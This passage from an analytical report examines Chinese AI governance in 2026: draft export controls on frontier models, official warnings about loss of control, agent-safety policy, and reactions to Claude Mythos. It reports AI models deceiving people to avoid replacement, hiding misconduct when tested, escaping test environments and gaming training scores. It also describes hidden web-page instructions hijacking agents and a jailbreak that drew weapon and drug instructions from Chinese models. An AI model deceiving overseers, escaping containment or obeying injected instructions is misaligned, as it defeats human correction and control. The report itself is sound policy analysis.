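Another ban covers large models that are trained on "core data" and offered as services. Chinese regulators use this term for data whose leak could pose a particularly serious threat to political security, the economy or social order. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence. A company would be exempt if the important data was legally public, or if it made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the company met further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the weights could be subject to control even if none of the data left China.

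The other bans include AI agents for highly sensitive settings and certain systems for detecting fake content in data that crosses China's borders.

The core-data ban probably wouldn't cover a laboratory that trains on web pages, books and computer code. Whether the ban on hacking technology would cover a general model is less clear, because general models tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming. If officials applied that ban to a general model, the developer couldn't publish the weights or use an automatic licence, which is available only for restricted technologies. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved only 32% of the hacking challenges in CAISI's evaluation, so the ban may be more of a problem for its successors.

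The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the controls on such technology were meant to prevent its misuse, for example by non-state or malicious groups, and to ensure that AI always stays under human control. But the draft only forbids exporting the technology. It would let a laboratory in Hangzhou go on building a system that can copy itself and escape from its sandbox, even though that system would be dangerous there too.

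### Three tests for a frontier model

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a frontier model. Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for training it or running it faster. A model would qualify by meeting any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it.
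- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in a public evaluation of overall performance, specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the parameter test applies only to models also trained on important data. Both law firms treat the parameter test and the data test as separate entries in the draft, so a model with two trillion parameters would need a licence whatever its training data.

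The compute threshold is the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's law on frontier models. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was estimated to have reached it. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

**A worked example.** A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text:

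training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of the network for each token, so only their active parameters count. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. Each training token therefore takes about 6 × 95 billion, or 570 billion, operations. Alibaba would have to train the model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations, the most for any Chinese model on Epoch's list, would cover only about 35 trillion tokens.

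The model is therefore probably far below the compute threshold, but it easily meets the parameter test. If it used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token, it would reach 10^26 operations after only 7 trillion tokens. The parameter test covers large models that Chinese laboratories have designed to need little computing power.

The table applies the tests to models for which figures are available.

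| Model | 10^26 operations | Two trillion parameters | Top ten | Would the draft cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No | No | First in use on OpenRouter | Yes, if officials accept that ranking |
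| Largest models from Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.AI | No | No, but near or above one trillion | Depends on the ranking | Unclear |

The draft doesn't specify which rankings count. Colville thinks officials might well accept OpenRouter's, because Xinhua and People's Daily already use it to show that Chinese models are popular abroad. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models and publishes how much they use each one. If its rankings count, a cheap model could need a licence because it has many users, even if others are much more capable.

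A laboratory could avoid the parameter test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, but a good model would probably appear in some top ten anyway. Larger models may soon reach the compute threshold too. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A 10-trillion-parameter model with the same share of active parameters as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 42 trillion tokens.

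### What happens to open weights

Companies wouldn't need a licence for technology that is already public. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, so foreigners could keep using them, but Moonshot would still need a licence to export its private training code. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through an app, a website or a programming interface (API), because the weights stay with the provider.

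New open releases would need a licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically. Its spokesperson said companies would basically be able to export as soon as they reported (*ji bao ji chu*). The same treatment would apply when Chinese companies build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there, do joint research with foreign resources or help write international standards. None of this is in force yet, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the promised licences as an existing exemption.

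China has no automatic licensing procedure for technology. It has had one for imported goods since 2004, which Colville says usually takes ten working days. At that speed, a laboratory would publish its weights two weeks late, a minor delay compared with the three to six months that companies waited to release their chatbots in 2023.

The first releases under the registration duty seem to have gone smoothly. On 20 October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software for running models more efficiently. Colville argues that the draft could cover it because it speeds up a model that leads OpenRouter's ranking. Two days later the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The whole process took six days at most. But officials had strong reason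 to make the first cases look easy, and registration is a lighter requirement than a licence.

### From the July talks to the October draft

The draft is milder than some of the ideas officials had considered that summer. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a July 2026 Reuters report published in The Straits Times, describes meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Reuters' unnamed sources said the ministry and companies had discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, though the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also raised the possibility of restricting who could fund AI start-ups and of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. They were worried about the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit weaknesses in software.

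Reuters couldn't learn how the limits on access would work, but it pointed to a roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May. They had proposed that developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Under their proposal, the most sensitive frontier models could not be published, or could be published only for use inside China.

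The October draft comes closest to the experts' lightest option, except for the narrow categories it would ban. The ministry says it listened to major companies before publishing the draft, and they may have persuaded it to protect open releases, as companies seem to have done with the rules on generative AI in 2023. But the July report describes only options, so officials may never have intended to go further.

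Beijing also benefits from open weights because they spread Chinese technology abroad, particularly in poorer countries that want cheap AI. The ministry promised extra help with exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Officials seem willing to tolerate open weights as long as they know about each release beforehand and can stop it.

### Reactions and the close of the comment period

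Chinese analysts quoted in the state-media report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) called the revision a routine update for a country that now exports technology as well as importing it. But Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that Beijing was targeting industries in which it has a growing advantage, and signalling that better relations with the West wouldn't make it stand still.

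The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy, who called the announcement "extremely expansive" but stressed that most export controls are not bans. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist, expected the United States to respond with its own restrictions. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer in Shenzhen, was more concerned about the registration duty, which can apply to acquisitions and intellectual property licences.

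The Indian Express opinion article *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that Beijing wants leverage more than safety. It points out that the draft also covers chip designs and methods for running different makers' chips together, which carry little risk of misuse but help China get around American controls. A popularity ranking doesn't measure danger either. The argument is convincing for the three frontier tests, but less so for the ban on hacking technology, where the ministry's fear of misuse is reasonable.

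The public comment period closed on 15 November. On 17 November, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the additions to the catalogue as a draft and registration as the only duty in force. Akin's analysis, posted on 20 November but seemingly written before the comment deadline, called the scope of both the controlled technologies and the registration duty unsettled. Companies must keep registering exports until a revised catalogue takes effect, and the ministries have set no date for that.

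### What Chinese laboratories could lose

Under the draft, a company can train a model of any size in China, use it internally and sell access to it abroad through an API without an export licence. The controls could therefore slow frontier development only indirectly, by leaving laboratories with less money, outside help or access to computing power abroad. The Straits Times nonetheless expects the restrictions on very large models to hamper development, because laboratories keep training bigger models.

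If approvals became slow or officials began to refuse them, Chinese laboratories could lose valuable outside help. ChinaTalk calls openness China's "secret sauce", which has brought its laboratories trust and users around the world. Foreign developers who download a model also find faults, adapt it to new hardware and publish improvements that the laboratory can use. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that rely on DeepSeek and Qwen. These businesses may choose an American or European model for their next product even before any approval is refused.

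Refusing an export licence would also hurt other Chinese laboratories. A company can't publish weights online for Chinese users without foreigners downloading them too, so a refusal would in practice keep the weights from most Chinese developers. Small laboratories that build on Alibaba's or DeepSeek's work would then have to train more of their own models from scratch, and they lack the chips to do so.

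The draft controls could raise or lower laboratories' revenue. Laboratories earn little directly from people who run their models for free, and some of those users might start paying for an API if they couldn't download the next model. Others choose open weights to keep their data on their own servers, and would be unlikely to send it to a company in China. Selling through foreign cloud services could also become harder. Z.AI, for example, offers its models on Amazon Web Services. If a future model met one of the tests and its weights weren't public, Z.AI would apparently need an ordinary licence to install it there, since the ministry has promised automatic licences only for lower-risk cases such as a provider's own cloud.

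The rules on source code and training methods pose a more direct risk to research. A laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia may have to send its code and methods there to train a model. The ministry offers automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and operate their own data centres abroad, but it doesn't mention rented ones. Companies may also need permission to share code with their own researchers overseas. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk says may refer to sharing within a corporate group.

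American rules may close off rented computing power before China's draft controls do. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If laboratories lose access this way, the US rule will be the cause, even if they would also have needed a Chinese licence.

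The bigger risk is that officials could later withdraw the automatic licences. In 2025 the commerce ministry disrupted supplies of rare earths around the world by processing ordinary licences slowly, and it could do the same with open weights without a new law. A laboratory close to AGI would almost certainly have a model in the top ten, so it would have to ask permission before publishing the weights. Officials would have good reasons to refuse, whether they feared the model or wanted to keep its advantages for China, but a refusal would not stop the laboratory from training its next model.

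## Official warnings that AI could escape human control

Since 2024 Chinese officials have warned that AI might one day escape human control. Specialists call this "loss of control", meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't stop or correct it. This concern seems more likely than any of the Party's others to lead to limits on AGI itself, because the danger comes from how capable a system is rather than from what it says or whose job it does. The warnings have become more explicit and now come from higher-ranking officials. In 2026 regulators also began turning them into duties for companies that develop AI agents, but no published rule limits how capable a model a laboratory may train.

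### Three versions of the safety framework

In September 2024, TC260, the standards committee behind the chatbot tests, published the first official text to describe AI escaping human control, under the CAC's guidance. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

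TC260 and the national cybersecurity emergency centre published version 2.0 a year later. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares the wording of the two versions. In the new one, AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A sudden leap would give regulators much less time to learn from early incidents than a gradual increase in danger would, so the new wording strengthens the case for preparing safeguards in advance. The drafters also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website related the principle to threats to human survival and referred to a possible "AI breaking loose".

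Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the three grading criteria: where people use the AI, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is. The intelligence criterion could one day justify stricter treatment of the most capable models, whatever their purpose. But the national standard that TC260 began preparing on this basis classifies applications of AI.

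The Carnegie Endowment describes version 2.0 of the framework as non-binding but useful for seeing how Chinese policymakers think about AI risks, and as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC has not rushed to issue more binding law since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. TC260 released version 3.0 in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

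### Xi's speech in Shanghai

In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event, which he had never attended before. He said AI should "always remain under human control" and told the authorities to pay close attention to its "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang had already argued at the previous year's conference that humans should always control AI. But Xi's words carry far more weight with officials deciding what to regulate. His speech created no legal duties, and he didn't say what companies should do to keep AI under control.

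In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of reports on the conference (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke thinks the distinction in Xi's speech between risks internal and external to AI systems overlaps with the Western distinction between systems that behave in ways their developers didn't intend and people who misuse them. In the same collection, Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me".

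Loke also notes that safety was only one of four points in Xi's programme for AI, and that openness was central to all four. Xi wants Chinese companies to keep sharing models and know-how with the world. This is hard to reconcile with keeping AI under control, because a company that has published a model's weights can't take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

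On 16 November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. Some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as an "intelligence burst".

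*Qiushi* tells Party officials how to think about policy, but its articles don't bind companies or regulators. Some readers may see this article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article also didn't call for slower development.

The journal had published more optimistic articles earlier in the year. In May Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, cited Xi's view that faster AI development was a strategic question for the country. In July a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping, with a headline that means roughly "Let technology always be a human tool", called AI a strategic technology that was reshaping society. These articles do not necessarily conflict with the November warning. Yu had also warned in 2025 that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological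 and nuclear weapons. Like many Chinese officials, he seems to want both faster progress and stronger safeguards.

### The OpenClaw warnings

The first big campaign by Chinese agencies on the safety of AI agents was about ordinary software. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes how the agencies reacted.

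On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its database of software vulnerabilities that some versions of OpenClaw were risky. In mid-March the cybersecurity emergency centre listed several dangers, including malicious add-ons and hidden web-page instructions that trick the agent into leaking data. It added that an agent might misunderstand what its user wants. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the software's mascot, warning that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The manual was a popular topic on the social network Xiaohongshu, drawing more than a million views.

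The emergency centre then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, running and removing the software safely, and an industry alliance tested the cloud services that many people use to run it.

Most of these dangers also exist in other software and have little to do with a machine seeking power. But an agent that deletes the wrong files because it misunderstood its user is a small example of loss of control. The episode also gave agencies a practical reason to work on stopping agents that misbehave, which they would have to learn to do before they could deal with more capable systems.

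TC260 set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that develops and tests models. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published in April covered more immediate concerns, including agents, humanlike services and data protection. That month, AI Safety in China reported on a 90-page TC260 study of agents, which describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. The study deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

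### What developers of agents must do

In May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. They should also tell users about decisions the agent makes on its own, and let users have the final say.

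Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy up its customer records, and the agent starts deleting records it has classed as duplicates. The developer would need monitoring to detect the unusual number of deletions, a way to withdraw the agent's access before it deletes more, and a backup from which to restore the data. Many customers, including banks, would demand these precautions anyway because they need to be able to stop an agent. The policy therefore probably burdens developers less than political tuning does, and it may help them sell agents.

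It isn't clear how strictly officials will enforce the policy. CNA calls it a set of rules, while The Straits Times calls it guidelines, and neither mentions penalties. Regulators have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told CNA it would be the world's first such standard.

| Measure | Who must act | What they must do | Effect on training |
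|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Nobody; advice only | Nothing | None |
| OpenClaw warnings, February and March 2026 | Nobody; advice to users, companies and cloud providers | Nothing | None |
| Ethics reviews, April 2026 | Universities, research institutes and companies | Review AI projects before they start | Could delay or stop a project |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Developers of agents | Detect, block and recover from improper behaviour; leave final decisions to users | No direct limit |
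| Mandatory standard for agents | Developers of agents, once it takes effect | Not yet settled | Not yet known |

The ethics reviews would become a real limit on training if reviewers began to reject projects over the risk of losing control of AI. No regulator has set a capability level above which a laboratory must stop.

The 2023 exemption for models not offered to the public could matter more as AI improves. The *Qiushi* warning is about AI improving itself, which would happen inside a laboratory, probably months before the public could use the result. If the standard for agents included the same exemption, it wouldn't apply to an agent that a laboratory uses to design and train its next model.

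### The Chinese case for slowing down

Several prominent Chinese scientists have asked for more caution. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Zheng Nanning, an academic who had lectured the Politburo on AI that April, argued that AI was already showing some ability to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control." He also warned that countries and companies that rushed to use AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight.

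Concordia AI notes that Zheng had not spoken publicly about such risks before. Nobody outside the meeting knows whether he raised them with the Politburo, though Xi asked for early warning and emergency response systems that day.

Zeng Yi, who researches AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads a safety institute in Beijing, went further in an interview with People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, on 9 January 2026. He called loss of control and a failure to give AI human-compatible goals the central risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect. He said leading models had already deceived people to avoid being replaced, and had hidden misconduct when they noticed they were being tested. He argued that developers should not weaken safeguards even if those safeguards might make a model less capable. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026),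 an English version of the interview, quotes him as saying "it is better to slow down a bit" than to seek quick success.

A government that followed this advice would place a binding constraint on AI. But Zeng distinguishes superintelligence from AGI, which he describes as a tool with many uses that approaches or reaches human intelligence. He wants to slow superintelligence, and he puts the greatest responsibility on advanced countries. An official could agree with him fully and still support DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI. However, the distinction may not hold in practice, because an AGI that could do the work of AI researchers might help build a superintelligence soon afterwards.

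Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University also warns that models are becoming more deceptive and that agents could cause unpredictable chains of failures. But he expects truly autonomous AGI to take another 15 to 20 years. If officials accept his estimate, they have little reason to restrict training now.

Some experts want to put these concerns into law. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed that developers monitor and assess the "extreme safety risks" of large models and take technical measures against catastrophes. A group at the China University of Political Science and Law wants developers to be accountable for such risks. In August a foreign ministry official said that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. But in April two articles in state media had argued against a comprehensive law, one because the conditions for it weren't yet in place and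 the other because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes a clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law, but the clause adds no new binding duties for developers.

### What regulators spend their time on

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute came back from the 2026 Shanghai conference with a different impression from Triolo's. His contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Officials were paying little attention to the possibility that AI could escape human control, and proposals about it were unlikely to get far. He thought officials would be more willing to cooperate against people who misuse AI to hack or make weapons.

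The rules support his view, since none of the 31 risks a company must test for before it registers a chatbot involves loss of control, even though the current standard took effect two months after version 2.0 of the framework appeared. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* similarly concluded that China's first national standards on AI security deal with present harms, not emerging risks from frontier models. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that Chinese officials and companies were mostly concerned with registration, content, copyright and American chip restrictions.

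Testing has also lagged behind the warnings. In February 2026 CAICT, Yu's think tank, added deception and loss of control to its safety tests. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. Its first results were for agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse dangerous tasks.

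Triolo is more impressed by the growing number of institutes working on these problems. He considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable of them, because it trains large models itself and knows how to examine them. But he found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings influence approvals. The CAC does get access to chatbots before their release, so it would be the obvious body to require such tests.

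Triolo is writing mainly about researchers and standards bodies, whereas Graylin is writing mainly about regulators and companies. Graylin's account may also now be somewhat out of date. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that frontier models required particular vigilance because they might escape test environments, bypass safety limits and attack real systems. The commerce ministry's October draft export controls cover similar behaviour, though only in exported technology.

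### Safety work in the laboratories

According to Graylin, Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as a matter of obeying the rules. They gave little priority to the risk of losing control of AI, and developers already found the existing rules burdensome. Several told him that American export controls were making AI more dangerous because the chip shortage left them with too little computing power for safety tests. This may be partly true, but the companies would want more chips even if they didn't need them for safety tests.

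By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary commitments to maintain safety teams, test their models and share some information about them. The commitments mention "frontier" risks without defining them, and the companies' disclosures about their practices are fairly general. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more specific framework, with warning signs and red lines for deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. The laboratory tested 18 leading models against it, but no company has to stop training if its model crosses a red line.

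Concordia AI's own monitoring suggests that safeguards aren't keeping up. In May 2026 it reported that models had become better at resisting misuse, but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of its monitoring platform three weeks earlier, so part of the increase might come from changes in method. Concordia AI also has a stake in the subject, since it earns its income from AI safety work and belongs to TC260's new working group.

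In August, the British government's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past the test environment meant to contain it. Moonshot didn't reply to Reuters' questions. American models have done similar things, and escaping a test environment isn't the same as escaping all human control. But the finding makes it harder for Chinese officials to present the danger as foreign, as the state security minister did a few weeks later in an article about American models.

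Some companies have begun taking their own precautions. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that Z.AI was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. DeepSeek was trying to stop agents from gaming the scores used to train them, and Moonshot was restricting Kimi's use for hacking. A staged release delays some customers' access, but the company can keep training in the meantime.

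These warnings have not made the laboratories less ambitious. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, is encouraged that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie now mention safety evaluation when discussing AGI. But jacquesthibs reports that Z.AI also wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". They are openly pursuing the kind of technology that *Qiushi* warned about, and no Chinese rule prevents this.

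### Worry, diplomacy or Party control

One explanation for the warnings is that Chinese leaders are sincerely worried. The warnings come from security agencies, technical committees and Party media as well as diplomats, and much of the follow-up work is too technical to impress anyone abroad. The manual on lobster farming, for example, was probably not written for foreigners. If the worry is sincere, officials could one day limit training, as Tegmark expects, but for now they may be undecided. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* seems to describe their position best. It says that loss of control has risen much higher on the agenda, but that the government hasn't made up its mind about it.

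Others think the warnings serve China's diplomacy. Xi gave his speech at the conference where China was promoting the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had joined the day before. The *Qiushi* article appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Version 3.0 of the framework also came out shortly before a meeting between Xi and Trump, but its timing is weaker evidence because TC260 had published both earlier versions in September too.

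The China Media Project quotes an official commentary expressing the hope that version 2.0 of the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. A researcher at the project tricked models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into giving instructions for making drugs and weapons, using a simple method that OpenAI had long since blocked. He concluded that when safety and national development conflict, the world should expect "China first, not safety first". The test concerned misuse, so it is weak evidence about loss of control, but it is a fair objection to the idea that heavy regulation has made Chinese models safe. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* adds that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led China's delegation at AI talks with the United States in 2024.

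A third possibility is that the Party mostly cares about its own control. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve that control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes it easy for officials to extend a rule against AI escaping human control to unwelcome political content. If a company has a way to stop an AI agent, the authorities could also order the company to use it for their purposes.

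But some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. The May policy gives the final decision to users, not officials. Zeng also said in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that it would be safer for a superintelligence to develop its own moral intuition than to rely on values imposed from outside. A Party concerned only with political obedience would hardly want its newspaper to print that idea.

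The three motives probably coexist. Officials can fear a machine they can't stop, enjoy the prestige of warning about it, and use the resulting rules to tighten censorship. So far they haven't had to choose among these motives, because the warnings have placed little burden on the laboratories.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

The mandatory standard for agents should provide the next evidence of officials' motives. If it consists mostly of content requirements, or gives officials the power to override an agent, political control will look like the main motive. If it sets measurable tests for whether people can stop an agent, and applies them to agents that laboratories use internally, sincere concern about losing control of AI will be the better explanation.

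The CAC could also add loss of control to the tests for registration. If it did so quietly, China would gain little credit abroad. The test would mean more if the CAC could refuse to register a model that failed. Giving the Shanghai AI Laboratory a legal right to examine unreleased models would be another sign that the government wanted to know whether they could escape human control.

If diplomacy is the main motive, we would expect officials to repeat the warnings before summits, drop them when talks with Washington break down, and word them more strongly for foreign readers than for Chinese ones. The *Qiushi* article is some evidence against the last prediction, since it appeared in a journal for Party officials.

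The clearest test of whether officials would give up national power to keep AI under human control would be a model such as a successor to Kimi K3 that performed as well as the best American models but repeatedly escaped from its test environment. Officials would be choosing human control if they told Moonshot to stop training the model until engineers could contain it, while American laboratories continued training theirs.

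## Beijing's response to Claude Mythos and to calls for a slowdown

Twice in 2026, Beijing chose to prioritize catching up with the United States in AI over holding back because of the technology's dangers. The first time was in spring, after Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. The second was in September, after the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development. Beijing still kept talking to Washington about limits that would apply to both countries.

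### Alarm over an American model

Before Mythos, AI tools could already find errors in code. Kevin Xu of the blog Interconnected says in ChinaTalk's July interview that the new ability is persistence. A model like Mythos can work through a project of 10, 20 or 50 steps over a long period, combining clues from many files and accounts into a working attack. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix the flaws first.

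A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026) says that Beijing reacted to Claude Mythos with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. The report doesn't name the officials or say whether they offered money, chips or only encouragement. If it is right, officials asked for a specific frontier capability, which goes well beyond the usual appeals to spread AI through the economy. Since hacking ability tends to rise with programming ability, a company that wants to match Mythos will probably need a better general model.

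Chinese officials could want a model like Mythos without believing in AGI. Anthropic doesn't serve China, so Chinese banks and ministries couldn't use Mythos to check their own systems, while selected American organisations could. A Chinese equivalent would help to close that gap, so caution about hacking and ambition to develop advanced AI were both reasons to build one.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that he expected the CAC to handle a Chinese Mythos by adding hacking tests to the checks companies already run before releasing a chatbot. If a model made a sudden leap, he expected the government to use it first to repair its own systems and critical infrastructure. Selected companies would then get access, and eventually the developer might publish the weights. The CAC had just made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against writing malicious code, which Sheehan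 saw as an early step in this direction. These measures would delay a model's release but not its training.

By then, Washington had moved faster and more visibly than Beijing to restrict a leading model because of its capabilities, although China has the more established system for approving chatbots. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the coming talks between the two countries, describes an order under American export rules that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. An executive order of June 2026 also set up voluntary, classified tests of hacking ability, for which companies may give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

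### Z.AI's claim to have matched Mythos

According to ChinaTalk, Z.AI co-founder Tang Jie told Elon Musk on X in June that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year. The American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. In August, Z.AI announced that it had already built one.

Mint reports the claim without giving any test results. One reason for caution is that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved less than half as many of CAISI's hacking challenges in April as GPT-5.5 did. Z.AI's model would have had to be far ahead of DeepSeek's to match the best American models, though the April results don't show what it could do in August.

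Z.AI's models have been useful to defenders. CNA reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, after American models proved less helpful. The American models were less helpful because they had tighter restrictions, so the case offers little evidence about which models were more capable.

Registration with the CAC wouldn't confirm the claim either. Sheehan said in July that the required tests didn't cover hacking. A good test would give Z.AI's model and Mythos the same simulated company network, time and computing budget, and count how often each got from a first flaw to full control of the network without help. A long list of bugs would prove much less, since weaker models could already find bugs.

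The announcement shows what Z.AI thought would impress customers and officials. The company probably would not have advertised a dangerous model if it had feared punishment for building one.

### The Touch High Project

In July Tang told Z.AI's employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He called this the "Touch High Project". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned because of the prospect of such systems, according to Mint.

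Tang also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI models reach their decisions. Such research could help engineers notice that a self-improving system has acquired aims they didn't intend. But Z.AI had raised only around $2 billion in total by Transformer's count, so most of the money would have to come from future sales or investors. Under Tang's plan, as Mint describes it, work on self-improvement doesn't have to wait for the safety research. If money ran short, the company would be under pressure to protect the work that makes its models more competitive.

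Tencent's chief AI scientist is also interested in using AI to build better AI, as are researchers at Alibaba, if Anthropic is right. But plans like Tang's may fail. Z.AI is a listed company with an interest in sounding ambitious, and a two-year programme could produce only ordinary tools for programmers.

Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Journal that an existential threat seemed distant because they were still months or more behind. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that people at American laboratories may be seeing more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She adds that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of studying how their work affects society. Chinese researchers should become more worried as their models improve if the lag is the main reason for their calm, but if the culture matters more, they might catch up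 with Mythos and still see no reason to slow down.

### Chen Yixin's order of dangers

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the CAC. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit calls it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses AI's dangers. The magazine's readers include the officials who regulate chatbots, and Puel notes that many others in China and abroad reprinted or analysed the article.

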